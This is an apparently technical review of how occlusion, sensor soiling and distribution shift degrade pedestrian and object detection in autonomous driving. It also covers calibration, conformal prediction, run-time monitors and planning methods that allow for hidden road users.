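| Detector | Reasonable | Heavy |
|---|---|---|
| Cascade R-CNN (2018) | 9.2% | 36.9% |
| CSP (2019) | 11.0% | 49.3% |
| APD (2020) | 8.8% | 46.6% |
| BGCNet (2020) | 8.8% | 43.9% |
| F2DNet (2022) | 8.7% | 32.6% |

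Even the best of these detectors had nearly four times the miss rate on heavily hidden people as on the reasonable subset, which researchers use most often to rank detectors. Performance on the reasonable subset also doesn't reliably predict performance on the heavy one. APD is slightly better than Cascade R-CNN on the reasonable subset, but its miss rate is about ten percentage points higher on the heavy one.

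A more serious objection, from Feifel and colleagues, is that the reasonable subset can leave out a pedestrian directly in front of the car while counting people on a distant pavement, because people are chosen for it by their visibility and height in pixels, not by whether the car might hit them. As one remedy, they propose a separate score for clearly visible people at least 190 pixels tall. In these images, that height corresponds to a distance of about 22 metres, which they calculate an emergency braking system needs at 30 km/h.

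Recent tests on CityPersons show how much the choice of subset and image size matters. *DensePed-Lite* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared small real-time detectors, including recent ones such as YOLOv13n and YOLO26n, with several larger models. Nearly all of them found only 50% to 54% of the people, and 76% to 81% of their reported boxes were correct. Wang and colleagues did not restrict the test to the reasonable subset, and they shrank the images from 2,048 pixels wide to 640 by 640, which leaves a distant pedestrian with very few pixels. The results therefore do not mean that detectors have become worse since F2DNet.

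Larger networks did not help much at this image size. RetinaNet, with 46 million parameters, found 50.9% of the people, and YOLOv5n, with 2.5 million, found 50.2%. The designs differ in other ways too, but the result suggests that the input limits these detectors more than network size does. Wang and colleagues modestly improved an existing network by, among other changes, lowering its confidence in boxes whose edges were uncertain. The share of people found rose from 51.3% to 52.9%, and the share of correct boxes rose from 76.0% to 79.7%.

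### Hiding people by degrees

The effect of occlusion is hard to isolate in street images because hidden people may also be far away or badly lit. *The Impact of Partial Occlusion on Pedestrian Detectability* (Gilroy, Mullins and colleagues, 2022) presents a test set built to isolate it, with 820 people in 724 images and occlusion from 0 to 99%, measured by the body-part rule. Some of the people are behind real objects, and in other images the researchers pasted an object over a fully visible person.

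The test covered seven popular detectors, all trained on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. The share of people detected began to fall markedly once they were more than 50% hidden. For RetinaNet, the weakest detector overall, the decline began at 30%. Each ten-point band of occlusion includes at least 55 people, so the result for a single band can have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. The overall decline is therefore more certain than the point where it begins.

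SSD and SSDlite still found most people at 60% occlusion, but they produced about 100 times as many false alarms as Faster R-CNN and R-FCN. SSD and SSDlite are *single-stage* detectors, which classify boxes across the whole image at once. Faster R-CNN and R-FCN are *two-stage* detectors, which first pick out promising regions and then classify only those. The difference in false alarms does not apply to RetinaNet, which is also a single-stage detector.

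In one image, Faster R-CNN produced four boxes, one of which was correct and had a confidence of 88%. SSD produced 84 boxes, and the only correct one had a confidence of about 20%. A car using SSD would have missed this person if it ignored boxes with a confidence below 50%. Much of SSD's apparent advantage on hidden people could therefore disappear at a threshold high enough to keep false alarms tolerable.

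The miss rate also depends on which part of the body is hidden. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) found that, for detectors trained on CityPersons, hiding any joint raised the miss rate, and hiding joints in the lower body raised it most. In the Caltech street videos, objects hide the lower part of a pedestrian more often than the upper part, as a parked car typically does. The CityPersons detectors also missed more people who stood with their legs together, as someone waiting at a crossing might, and more people seen from the side.

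Gilroy and colleagues compared people whose heads were visible with people whose heads were hidden, and found that detection fell in both groups as occlusion increased. A designer therefore cannot assume that a detector will find a pedestrian just because her head shows above a car roof.

A more recent experiment found a similar decline in a different task. Fischer, Sundermeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of a Shared Canonical Object Frame from In-the-Wild Videos*, built a model that estimates which way an object is facing, using DINOv3, a large general-purpose vision network. They covered part of each object with a black rectangle and counted how often the estimate was within 30 degrees of the truth:

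| Share of the object's box covered | Correct orientation |
|---|---|
| 0% | 79.8% |
| 40% | 74.8% |
| 50% | 70.8% |
| 70% | 44.0% |
| 80% | 20.4% |

The model received each object's position in advance, so the experiment tests orientation estimates rather than detection. Orientation is still relevant to driving because the direction a vehicle faces helps a planner predict where it will go.

Accuracy does not always fall sharply once more than 50% of an object is hidden. In a second test, Fischer and colleagues used more realistic obstructions, and their model was still right 63.0% of the time with 60–80% of the object hidden. A competing model, OrientAnything V2, scored 70.6%, only about six percentage points below its result on unobstructed objects, but it had the advantage of larger input images, and its training images overlapped with the test set. Accuracy also depends on what hides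 the object, how much detail the image contains and what data the model was trained on.

Knowledge of the surroundings can make up for some of the missing detail. In *Improving Classification of Occluded Objects through Scene Context*, King, Leeds and colleagues (2025) trained separate detectors for cupboards, counters and refrigerators, and used whichever matched the scene. On a small set of partly hidden groceries, recall rose from 70.3% to 85.5%. A second method multiplied the score for each possible object by how often that object occurred in that kind of scene, and raised recall only to 71.0%.

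The second method also risks rejecting objects in unexpected places. In the grocery data, cartons of orange juice never appeared in a cupboard, so the method would reject a carton there however clearly it was visible. A vehicle that used context in this way could reject a pedestrian on a motorway for the same reason.

### Results on KITTI

Onyenweaku, Adele and colleagues (2026), in *Occlusion for Free*, give separate miss rates for three levels of occlusion. They trained YOLOv8x, the largest version of a widely used detector, on KITTI and tested it on 709 pedestrians in other KITTI images. It missed 3% of fully visible pedestrians, 10% of partly hidden ones and 27% of largely hidden ones. Its overall miss rate, according to the counts in the paper, was about 9%. A developer who looked only at the overall rate would not know that the detector missed largely hidden pedestrians much more often.

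The 27% figure has a margin of error of about eight percentage points, because the counts imply that only about 120 of the pedestrians were largely hidden. These pedestrians were also farther away on average, at 16.9 metres compared with 13.2, so distance may explain a small part of the gap.

Newer versions of YOLO do not necessarily find more people. In Wang and colleagues' tests on CityPersons, the smallest YOLOv8 model found 51.8% of people and the smallest model of the newer YOLO26 found 49.6%.

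A detector that finds a partly hidden person may still locate her incorrectly. Among the largely hidden pedestrians that YOLOv8x found, 15% had a box more than 10% too short, compared with 1% of the fully visible ones. A system with only a camera may estimate distance from the height of the box, because people look smaller when they are farther away. If the box is 10% too short, a person 17 metres away appears to be nearly 19 metres away, which makes the situation look safer than it is.

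### Three attempts to improve detection

Onyenweaku and colleagues tried three common remedies for occlusion. *Depth fusion* gives the detector both the image and an estimate of the distance to every point in it. *Occlusion augmentation* covers parts of the training images so that the detector learns from incomplete views. *Attention* adds a network component that gives more weight to the visible parts of a person.

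The effect of occlusion was measured with *mAP50*, a score between 0 and 1 that averages precision over all levels of recall. A detected box counts as correct if its overlap with the labelled box (intersection over union) is at least 0.5. The score reflects both precision and recall, so 0.88 does not mean that a detector finds 88% of people.

| Remedy | Dataset and model | Change in mAP50 | Change on hard cases |
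|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion augmentation | KITTI, large | +0.009 | +0.041 |
| Occlusion augmentation | CityPersons, large | +0.001 | −0.004 |
| Depth fusion (MiDaS) | KITTI, large | −0.023 | −0.012 |
| Depth fusion (Depth Anything V2) | KITTI, small | −0.056 | −0.093 |
| Attention | KITTI, small | −0.030 | −0.055 |

Only occlusion augmentation helped, and only on KITTI. Its effect may have been limited partly because the researchers applied it only where more than half of the pedestrian would remain visible, so it added no examples of mostly hidden people.

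Depth fusion probably failed because depth estimates are least useful where one object overlaps another. Inside the box of a partly hidden person, the nearest surface usually belongs to the object in front, and the estimates blur at its edges. (The researchers later used this weakness to recognise when a person is partly hidden.)

These results show that a developer cannot assume a remedy will work just because it is plausible or improved the score on one dataset. They do not rule out the remedies in general. The two tests with the small model each used a single training run, and other versions of depth fusion or attention might work better.

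### From German roads to Lagos

A detector can also do well on its own benchmark and badly elsewhere. Onyenweaku and colleagues labelled 1,290 pedestrians in 350 street images from Lagos, Nigeria, and tested detectors that had never seen such images:

| Training data | mAP50 on the same dataset | mAP50 in Lagos |
|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 0.88 | 0.45 |
| KITTI with occlusion augmentation | 0.89 | 0.42 |
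| CityPersons | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| CityPersons with occlusion augmentation | 0.72 | 0.71 |

The detector trained on KITTI scored about half as high in Lagos as on its own dataset, a clear case of distribution shift, while the one trained on CityPersons scored slightly higher in Lagos than on its own. A buyer who compared the detectors' scores on their own datasets would have chosen the wrong one for Lagos. Those scores come from different images, and KITTI's may be easier.

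Occlusion augmentation did not help in Lagos either. It appears to have made the scores slightly worse, but they varied so much between training runs that the difference may be due to chance.

The test does not show why training on CityPersons worked better than training on KITTI. The datasets differ in size, crowding, variety of scenes, location, cameras and labelling methods, any of which could be responsible. The Lagos images have no occlusion labels, so it is unclear whether the KITTI detector failed mainly on hidden people. Developers therefore need labelled images from the place where they intend to use the system.

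### Dirty lenses and missing lidar points

Other tests measure the effect of a blocked sensor. Kumar, Brophy and colleagues (2025), in *Descriptor*, tested three models on the artificially soiled images of Occluded nuScenes, and the models' scores fell by 14% to 28%. SimpleBEV, which marks the areas that vehicles occupy, had the largest drop, from 47.4 to 34.3. The models performed different tasks, so the drops do not show which is the most robust.

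In a separate paper, *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion* (2025), Kumar, Brophy and colleagues studied one model in more detail. BEVFusion combines camera and lidar data into a single overhead view, where it detects objects. The researchers blurred parts of the camera images to imitate a soiled or fogged lens, and randomly deleted lidar points to imitate fog and rain. The model had been trained only on clean data.

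With the camera alone, blurring reduced mean average precision from 35.6% to 20.9%. With clean lidar data as well, the same blurring reduced it only from 68.5% to 65.7%. BEVFusion achieved 64.7% with lidar alone, so adding the soiled camera improved the result slightly.

Losing lidar points did more damage:

| Lidar points removed | Lidar alone | Lidar with a clean camera |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 64.7 | 68.5 |
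| 30% | 62.6 | 67.3 |
| 60% | 56.9 | 64.0 |
| 80% | 48.1 | 59.1 |
| 90% | 34.1 | 50.1 |

The clean camera added about four points to the score when the lidar was intact and 16 when 90% of the lidar points were missing. Adding even a tenth of the lidar points to the camera raised the score from 35.6 to 50.1. A second type of sensor therefore helps most when the first is degraded, provided that the second is not degraded too.

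Missing lidar points can also delay a detection. In one example, the model with 90% of the points removed and no camera missed an object that it found five samples later, when the object was closer. nuScenes has two samples per second, so the delay was up to 2.5 seconds. A car at 40 km/h travels about 28 metres in that time, which is most of the 35 metres it needs to stop comfortably behind a stationary car.

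Detectors could do worse in real bad weather than these tests suggest. Kumar and colleagues degraded one sensor at a time, whereas thick fog affects cameras and lidar together. They also removed lidar points evenly across the scene, so most nearby objects kept a few points. Mud on a lidar would remove every point in one direction, including all those from a pedestrian standing there. In *Descriptor*, Kumar and colleagues provide software that imitates such blind spots, and acknowledge that artificial blockages only approximate real ones.

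### Single images and repeated misses

None of these tests covers a complete production system. The researchers used publicly available detectors and datasets, while the companies that operate driverless cars have their own models, more sensors and much more data. Their systems may miss far fewer hidden people, but these benchmarks don't measure the difference.

The pedestrian tests also score each image separately, so a miss rate of 27% does not show how many of the missed people were lost only briefly, which a tracker can compensate for, and how many were never detected.

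The KITTI results suggest that some people are persistently hard to detect. Onyenweaku and colleagues trained YOLOv8x three times from different random starting points. The three versions missed an average of about 62 of the 709 pedestrians, and all three missed the same 27. If their errors had been independent, at the miss rates for each level of occlusion, only about three pedestrians would have been missed by all three. Running several copies of the same type of detector would therefore provide much less protection than one would expect from their separate miss rates.

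This comparison tested different versions of a detector on the same images, so it does not show how long one detector would keep missing a person in video, which also depends on how the person moves. If a pedestrian about half a metre wide walks out from behind a van at 1.5 metres per second, she goes from wholly hidden to half visible in about 0.17 seconds, ignoring the car's own motion. That is fewer than two frames at ten frames per second. The detector's miss rate for partly hidden people hardly matters in this case, because she is soon in plain view and the danger comes from the time she was wholly hidden. If she instead stands behind a parked car with only her upper body showing, she may stay half hidden for several seconds, and a detector that misses her in the first frame may well miss her in the next thirty frames.

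## Experiments on confidence scores: can a system tell when it is likely to be wrong?

If a car could identify which of its detections were likely to be wrong, it could slow down or check again. The most obvious sign of a likely error is a low confidence score, if the score can be trusted as a probability. Researchers have also compared several models, estimated how much of an object is hidden, added statistical error margins and built separate monitors. Most of these methods work better for objects the detector has reported than for objects it has missed.

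### Calibration

A detector is *calibrated* if its confidence scores match how often it is right. About 80% of the boxes it scores near 0.8, for example, should contain a real object. Testers measure this by running the detector on a labelled test set, sorting its boxes into bins by score, and comparing each bin's average score with the share of its boxes that contain a real object. The counts below are invented and cover 1,000 boxes.

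| Confidence | Boxes | Average confidence | Real objects | Share real | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3–0.5 | 200 | 40% | 60 | 30% | 10 |
| 0.5–0.7 | 200 | 60% | 100 | 50% | 10 |
| 0.7–0.9 | 300 | 80% | 210 | 70% | 10 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 300 | 95% | 270 | 90% | 5 |

This detector is overconfident in every bin. Its *expected calibration error*, the average gap weighted by the number of boxes in each bin, is 8.5 percentage points. Developers can correct much of this error without retraining the detector by replacing each score with the frequency they observed, so a score of 0.8 becomes 0.7.

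The correction is reliable only in conditions like those of the labelled set. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) fitted a model that estimates the probability that each of a detector's boxes is real. On new images from the dataset used for fitting, the model's expected calibration error was only 0.11 percentage points. In photographs of real fog from another dataset, it gave some boxes a probability of about 9%, but 17% of them were real. A car that ignored such boxes would discard real objects nearly twice as often as its developers expected.

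Correcting the scores also doesn't make the detector better at finding objects in fog. In earlier work that Taylor and colleagues review, recalibration reduced one measure of calibration error on artificially foggy street images from 18.5 to 10.0, but fog still made the boxes less accurate.

### Why a miss has no score

Calibration describes only the boxes that a detector produces. The boxes in the table contain 640 real objects. If the test images had 700 objects, the detector missed 60 of them, or 9%. If they had 1,000, it missed 360, or 36%. The table would be the same in both cases, even after a perfect correction of the scores.

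The same problem arises on the road. A car with calibrated scores can estimate its number of false alarms without any labels, because ten boxes that are each 90% likely to be real will include one false alarm on average. It cannot estimate its misses this way, because it has no list of the objects it missed. Lowering the score threshold turns only some misses into low-scoring boxes. Taylor and colleagues kept every box with a score of at least 0.001, and their detector still had no matching box for 11% to 18% of objects.

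### High confidence in the wrong object

A robot that has to pick up a particular can from a crowded table often can't see it from its usual camera position. Some robots use a detector's confidence to decide whether to move the camera. This works only if confidence falls when the can is hidden. *Detector Confidence Signals Presence Rather Than Occlusion in Cluttered Manipulation* (He, 2026) tested that assumption in a simulator.

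Each scene had a target (a soup can, a milk carton or a can of tomato sauce) behind 3, 6, 9 or 12 other groceries. The simulator gave an exact count of the target's visible pixels, and the target counted as visible if at least 40 of them showed. The test covered three models that look for whatever object a user names in words:

| | Grounding DINO | OWLv2 | SAM 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between score and visibility | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
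| Confident detections on the target, 3 objects in front | 29% | 100% | 100% |
| Confident detections on the target, 12 objects in front | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With 12 objects in front of it, the target was visible in only 12% of scenes, yet Grounding DINO's average confidence was about 0.40, the same as with three objects. It was drawing its boxes around similar groceries nearby. A high score was good evidence that something like the target was in the picture, but not that the robot could see the target itself. A car could have a similar problem when one pedestrian stands behind another, because a high score for "pedestrian" does not show that both are on the car's object list.

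OWLv2's score fell as the target disappeared, but this did not give a useful threshold. At a threshold that accepted 95% of the scenes with a visible target, OWLv2 also reported the target in 95% of the most heavily occluded scenes. Confidence could also fall when nothing was hidden. When the other groceries stood in a ring around the target, the target stayed visible in almost every scene, but the share of scenes in which the detector reported it fell from 100% to about 40%.

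The confidence scores greatly understated how much moving the camera helped. In the scenes with 12 objects in front, the best of 24 camera positions always showed the target, an improvement of 88 percentage points over the fixed camera. Measured by Grounding DINO's confidence, the improvement was only 8 points. In a separate test with 40 scenes, software selected the three views with the highest scores for the target and combined them with depth data. It then located the target in every scene, compared with 5% of scenes using the fixed camera.

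The estimated position was within 10 cm of the true one in 58% of scenes, up from 2%. The median error was 9.8 cm, more than the width of a typical soup can, so many attempts to grasp the target would probably still fail. The experiment did not use a physical robot or measure how long the extra views would take.

He also ran Grounding DINO on real video. In 138 frames where the object's visible area had shrunk to less than 30% of its usual size, the model returned a box for the object 99% of the time, and 94% of those boxes were in the wrong place. Similar objects nearby explain only some of the misplaced boxes. In clips with only one object of that kind, the box was on the object in just 8% of such frames. The matching rule may have contributed, because a box counted as correct only if it had an overlap of more than half with the visible area, which was often small.

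### When several models agree

An *ensemble* is a group of models that process the same input. If they disagree, at least one of them must be wrong, so disagreement is a useful warning. For example, if three of five models give a stop sign a score of 0.9 and the other two give it 0, the standard deviation of their scores is 0.44. Agreement is harder to interpret, because the standard deviation is zero both when all five models give the sign 0.95 and when all five fail to detect it.

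In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, a 2026 study from the American standards institute NIST, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues tested five detectors on a car approaching a stop sign. They required an average score of at least 0.75 before the car reached its stopping distance, the last point at which it could stop comfortably. In two runs with a real, human-driven car, someone stood partly in front of the sign.

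At 25 mph, the average score stayed near zero from 39 metres away until the car reached its stopping distance of 19 metres, and it did not pass 0.75 until the car was about 13 metres from the sign. Between 39 and 19 metres the models hardly differed, so a system that took their agreement to mean it was safe would have had no warning.

At 10 mph, the average passed 0.75 at about 28 metres, then fell from 0.85 to 0.15 when the car was 10 metres away. It recovered at about 7 metres, just before the stopping distance of 6 metres. The models' outputs differed widely during this drop, which would have been a useful warning.

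Two runs are too few to show how often models agree on a miss, but the same thing happened in simulation. In one simulated scene, a parked ambulance hid part of the sign in clear weather. At 30 mph, the car needed 25.55 metres to stop. The average score was close to zero at that distance and passed 0.75 only at about half that distance. Vassilev and colleagues chose this scene as an illustration from 972 combinations of weather and obstruction, so it does not give a failure rate either.

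The method may exaggerate agreement, because it replaces every score below 0.20 with zero. Five models that gave an object different scores, all below 0.20, would therefore appear unanimous. All five models were also trained on the same collection of photographs, which makes shared mistakes more likely.

### Detecting occlusion from two distance estimates

If a system can tell that a person is partly hidden, its planner can allow for a larger error in her position, even if the detector can't see more of her. Onyenweaku and colleagues found a way to infer this with a single camera by comparing two estimates of the person's distance, without training a model on occlusion labels.

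The first estimate of her distance uses the height of her box. It equals f × S / h, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels, S is an assumed body height and h is the box's height in pixels. A parked car in front of her legs barely changes this estimate, as long as the detector draws the box around her whole body. The second estimate uses a depth map, produced by a neural network, which gives the distance to every point in the image. The method takes d, the distance to the nearest surface inside the box. When a parked car hides her legs, that surface is usually part of the car.

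The two estimates for one fully visible pedestrian were 10.5 and 10.7 metres. For a partly hidden one in the same image, they were 20.8 metres from the box height and 13.6 metres from the depth map. Dividing the depth-map estimate by the box-height estimate gives d × h / (f × S). The method treats f and S as the same for everyone in the image, so they do not affect the ranking and the score is d × h. A low score means the person is probably partly hidden.

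On KITTI, the score had an AUC of 0.909 for heavy occlusion. If we pick one heavily hidden and one fully visible pedestrian at random, the score ranks them correctly about 91% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For partly hidden pedestrians, the AUC was 0.775. Distance alone does not explain the result for heavy occlusion, because the AUC was still 0.894 to 0.925 among people at similar distances.

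The ranking is reliable only if the depth network's error is close to a constant factor. If the network overestimates every distance by 20%, the order of the scores stays the same. If it adds 2 metres to every distance, the score depends partly on distance, because a visible person's score is 40% too high at 5 metres but only 10% too high at 20 metres.

Developers can check for this without occlusion labels by testing whether the score correlates with distance among people in plain view. The correlation was −0.07 on KITTI and −0.61 after the researchers added 2 metres to the depth estimates. The check matters because the method does not work on every camera. On a small robot with a camera 19 cm above the ground, the score found hidden people no better than flagging the smallest boxes did.

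The score also covers only people the detector found, not the 27% of largely hidden pedestrians it missed. The researchers did not test the score at night, in rain or in dense crowds. Computing the score takes only 0.3 milliseconds, but the depth network took about six seconds per image on a laptop processor, so a vehicle would need faster hardware or a smaller network.

### Conformal prediction

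*Conformal prediction* uses a record of past errors to set a margin that will be large enough at a chosen rate. Suppose developers want 99% of a detector's boxes to contain the whole person. They have 999 labelled detections of people, none of which they used in training. They would then:

1. Record, for each person, how many pixels the detector's box would have to grow on every side to contain the whole labelled box.
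2. Sort the 999 errors from smallest to largest.
3. Take the 990th smallest error, which might be 14 pixels.
4. Widen every new box by 14 pixels on each side.

A new person's error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in a ranking of all the errors, old and new, so it has a 99% chance of being among the 990 smallest, in which case the margin is large enough. In general, the right place in the list is (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, where α is the permitted error rate and n is the number of calibration cases. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) gives a proof of this rule, which needs no assumption about how the model works or how its errors are distributed.

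Developers can also set a separate margin for each side of the box. In the standard method, which *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (2026) describes, they divide the permitted error rate equally among the four sides. If the permitted rate is 1%, each side may fail in 0.25% of cases, and its margin is the 998th smallest error out of 999.

Margins from conformal prediction can be much more reliable than those from an ensemble. Taylor and colleagues summarise an earlier test in which 90% of the true boxes were meant to fall within the margins. With conformal prediction 88% did, compared with 21% for an ensemble.

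The guarantee assumes that a new case resembles the calibration cases closely enough that nobody could pick it out from the errors alone. Fog, a different city or a new camera can break this assumption. So can video, because its frames are not independent.

### Calibration by group

Even when the assumption is true, the 99% is an average over everyone. Suppose 50 of the next 1,000 people are heavily hidden. The guarantee allows about ten failures, and if all ten are among the heavily hidden people, the margin fails for 20% of them. Some imbalance between hidden and visible people is likely because detectors draw less accurate boxes around hidden people.

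Without further assumptions about the data, a margin cannot be guaranteed for every individual case, as *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (2024) explains, but it can be guaranteed for each group. Developers sort the calibration cases into groups, such as visible and heavily hidden, and repeat the procedure within each one. This method, which the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) calls *Mondrian conformal prediction*, requires each case to belong to only one group. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends it to overlapping groups, such as heavily hidden people and people at night.

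Each group needs at least 99 cases of its own for a 1% error rate. With exactly 99, the margin is the largest error in the group, so a single inaccurate box determines it. Heavily hidden people are rare in most datasets, and the KITTI test set had only about 120 of them.

The car also has to know which group a new case belongs to. It could use the occlusion score for this, but the guarantee would then apply to people with low scores, who are not always the ones actually hidden. Weather is also hard to classify. Taylor and colleagues could not reliably separate fog from other conditions in camera images.

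### Limiting the number of misses

Widening boxes doesn't help when the detector misses a person entirely. *Conformal risk control* addresses this by calibrating the confidence threshold. Developers lower the threshold until the average share of objects missed per calibration image, after a small correction for the number of images, is within a chosen limit. With 99 images and a limit of 20%, the average before correction can be at most 19.2%.

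*Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (Andéol, Mossina and colleagues, 2025) combined this step with wider boxes and a list of possible classes for each object. Taylor and colleagues repeated the procedure on 2,500 everyday photographs with a total error budget of 10%. In four versions of the test, the error rate was between 8.3% and 10.0%. But one version stayed within the budget by listing an average of 67 possible classes for each object, which would be of little use to a planner.

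Taylor and colleagues set a limit of 20% missed objects for a detector on driving images. When they used one threshold for all types of bad weather, the detector missed 25.1% of objects in fog. With a separate threshold for each type of weather, it missed 18.8% to 19.4% of objects in each type, with 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image.

A threshold calibrated on clear days missed 28% to 36% of objects at night. Separate night thresholds brought the miss rate back to 20%, but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image. No car could brake for all of those, and a 20% miss rate is still far too high for a detector working alone. The allowed miss rate could not go much lower, because some objects had no matching box at any threshold.

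An earlier test on railway signals, which Taylor and colleagues also summarise, used 3,414 images from a train driver's cab. The detectors' boxes had to be stretched by a factor of 1.56 to meet a target for the share of each signal's area they covered. A stricter method, requiring boxes to cover whole signals, needed a factor of 9.83. Two of the three detectors could not meet the target however large the margin, because they found no signal at all in some images, leaving no box to widen.

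*Conformal Risk Control for Pulmonary Nodule Detection* (2024) applies the threshold method to lung scans. Taylor and colleagues report that, with a 10% limit on misses, the method produced 2.25 false alarms per scan for nodules that at least three doctors had marked. On a set that included nodules with less agreement among the doctors, it produced 118 per scan. Limiting misses therefore leads to many more false alarms when the objects are ambiguous.

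The same idea can apply to a single warning from a robot or alarm instead of a list of objects. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) uses it to limit how often a camera-based alarm misses a fire. The paper cites work by Luo and colleagues that gave robot warning systems a provable limit on missed warnings.

### Run-time monitors

A *run-time monitor* checks the perception component while the machine is in use and triggers a response when it finds a problem. Ferreira and colleagues group monitors by what they check:

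| What the monitor checks | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The image | A network trained on normal images tries to reconstruct it, and a poor result suggests something unusual | Does not show where this particular detector is weak |
| The detector's inner layers | Their activity is compared with patterns from training | Results vary with the layer and the dataset |
| The detector's output | An object that flickers in and out between frames is suspicious | An object that the detector never finds cannot flicker |
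| Another sensor | Boxes are compared with lidar data or a second camera | Less help with an object's class than with its position |

A flicker check would probably have detected the sudden drop in confidence in Vassilev and colleagues' run at 10 mph. It could not have helped at 25 mph, because the sign did not appear on the list until the car was too close. If a detector misses an object in every frame, the most promising check is another sensor, as long as the same fog or obstruction does not affect it too.

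Researchers usually score a monitor by the share of errors it catches and the share of correct outputs it wrongly rejects. One common measure is the share of errors caught when the monitor accepts 95% of correct outputs. At ten frames per second, a monitor with this setting raises a false alert about every two seconds. If perception is wrong in 1% of frames and the monitor catches 80% of those errors, then 10,000 frames produce 80 correct alerts and 495 false ones. Only 14% of the alerts are correct, so a car could not make an emergency stop for each one.

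Many studies test only whether a monitor recognises unfamiliar images. Ferreira and colleagues argue that a monitor should recognise wrong outputs instead, because a detector can handle an unfamiliar image correctly and fail on a familiar one. In their earlier tests, several monitors performed poorly, although the original papers had reported good results. They also recommend testing the monitor in the whole machine, where testers can measure both the accidents it prevents and the time lost to false alerts.

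When a monitor finds a problem, the simplest response is to switch to a basic controller that does not use the faulty component. Such a controller is hard to build for a car that gets most of its information from cameras, so the car usually hands control to a human or brakes hard. A human may not react in time, and an emergency stop on a motorway can cause a crash.

Some problems allow a milder response. The machine can switch to a backup sensor, remove the effect of fog or water drops from the image, or examine the uncertain area at higher resolution. If it cannot distinguish a car from a truck, it could treat the object as a vehicle. However, most research on monitors covers only how to raise the alert, and Ferreira and colleagues consider the design of safe responses a neglected problem.

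## Planning methods that allow for unseen road users

Confidence scores and monitors are little help when a pedestrian is completely hidden behind a van. The planner can still allow for her if it treats areas the sensors cannot see as unknown rather than empty. An object list alone is not enough for this, because it contains no objects for either a clear stretch of pavement or a hidden one. The planner also needs a record of what the sensors can see at each moment.

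### Stopping within the visible distance

The simplest case is a stationary object hidden beyond a bend or the top of a hill. To be safe, the car must be able to stop within its sight distance, d. Let v be its speed, t the delay before the brakes act and a the deceleration. The car covers v·t during the delay and v²/(2a) while braking, so it needs:

v·t + v²/(2a) ≤ d

Solving for speed gives v ≤ √(a²t² + 2ad) − at. With an assumed delay t of 0.3 seconds and hard braking a of 7 m/s², a sight distance d of 12 metres allows a speed of up to about 40 km/h.

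At 50 km/h the same car needs about 18 metres to stop, and it travels 4 of them before the brakes act. If the object is 12 metres away, the car hits it at about 33 km/h. An extra 10 km/h makes this much difference because a braking car loses most of its speed in the last few metres.

The safe speed depends on the delay and the road surface as well as how far the car can see. With a delay of one second, 12 metres of visibility allows only 28 km/h. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 4 m/s², the same visibility allows 31 km/h.

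### Passing before someone could step out

A person behind a parked van is a different case, because she also needs time to reach the car's path. If the gap between the side of the van and the car's path is g, and her speed is w, she reaches the path g/w seconds after she steps out.

The car avoids her if it can stop before the point where she crosses, or if its front has already passed that point when she gets there. It hits her only if it is too close to stop and too far away to get past. The car is too close to stop when the remaining distance is less than v·t + v²/(2a), and it can get past when the distance is less than v·g/w. There is no dangerous position in between as long as the first distance is no greater than the second, which gives:

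v ≤ 2a(g/w − t)

With the same delay and braking as before, the highest safe speeds are:

| Gap between van and car's path | Person walking at 2 m/s | Person running at 4 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 10 km/h | none |
| 1.5 m | 23 km/h | 4 km/h |
| 2 m | 35 km/h | 10 km/h |
| 3 m | 60 km/h | 23 km/h |

A runner crosses a 1-metre gap in a quarter of a second, before the brakes act, so no speed is completely safe. The calculation assumes that she becomes visible only when she is level with the side of the van, and it leaves out the chance that she walks into the side of the car. Even so, it shows that the result depends heavily on an extra metre of clearance and on the speed the planner assumes for a hidden pedestrian.

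### Where a hidden road user could be

Real junctions have many hidden areas, and most of them don't matter to the car. Orzechowski, Meyer and Lauer (2018), in *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification*, find the ones that do in four steps:

1. Draw rays outwards from the sensor. Each ends at the first surface it hits or at the sensor's maximum range, and together the ends form the outline of the visible region.
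2. Lay this outline over a road map. Wherever it crosses a lane, a vehicle could come into view.
3. Discard the crossings that pose no threat, such as those on lanes that never meet the car's route, lanes where traffic is driving out of view and lanes where traffic has to give way.
4. Place one imaginary vehicle at each remaining crossing. It may be anywhere across the lane, point up to 22.5 degrees to either side, and travel at any speed from zero to 110% of the limit.

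One vehicle at the edge of the view is enough for each lane, because any vehicle farther back would arrive later.

*Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules* (Koschi and Althoff, 2020) adds imaginary pedestrians, cyclists and stationary vehicles. The method can also treat a doorway as a place where pedestrians appear. At one simulated city junction, with a sensor range of 33 metres, it placed 3 moving vehicles, 2 cyclists and 24 stationary obstacles.

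### Worst-case planning with reachable sets

The planner then works out where each imaginary road user could go. Its *reachable set* contains every position it could occupy at a given time within certain limits on speed, acceleration and direction. For a vehicle of known speed and heading that can accelerate at up to 10 m/s² in any direction, the set after one second is a circle with a radius of 5 metres, centred on where the vehicle would be if it kept its speed and heading. After two seconds the radius is 20 metres.

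The set is larger for a hidden vehicle because its starting speed is unknown. Orzechowski and colleagues combine the circles for all possible starting states, then keep only the positions that the vehicle could reach by following its lane within the assumed top speed. Their planner looks 2.25 seconds ahead. On a road with a limit of 14 m/s, the vehicle could be anywhere in the first 35 metres of the lane after that time.

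A path that never touches these sets is safe against every movement the limits allow. The planner keeps this guarantee as the car drives by always having an escape path. Every tenth of a second, it searches for a path that begins with the intended move and ends in a safe state, usually a full stop. If it finds one, the car makes the first tenth of a second of the move; otherwise, the car follows the escape path that the planner checked in the previous cycle.

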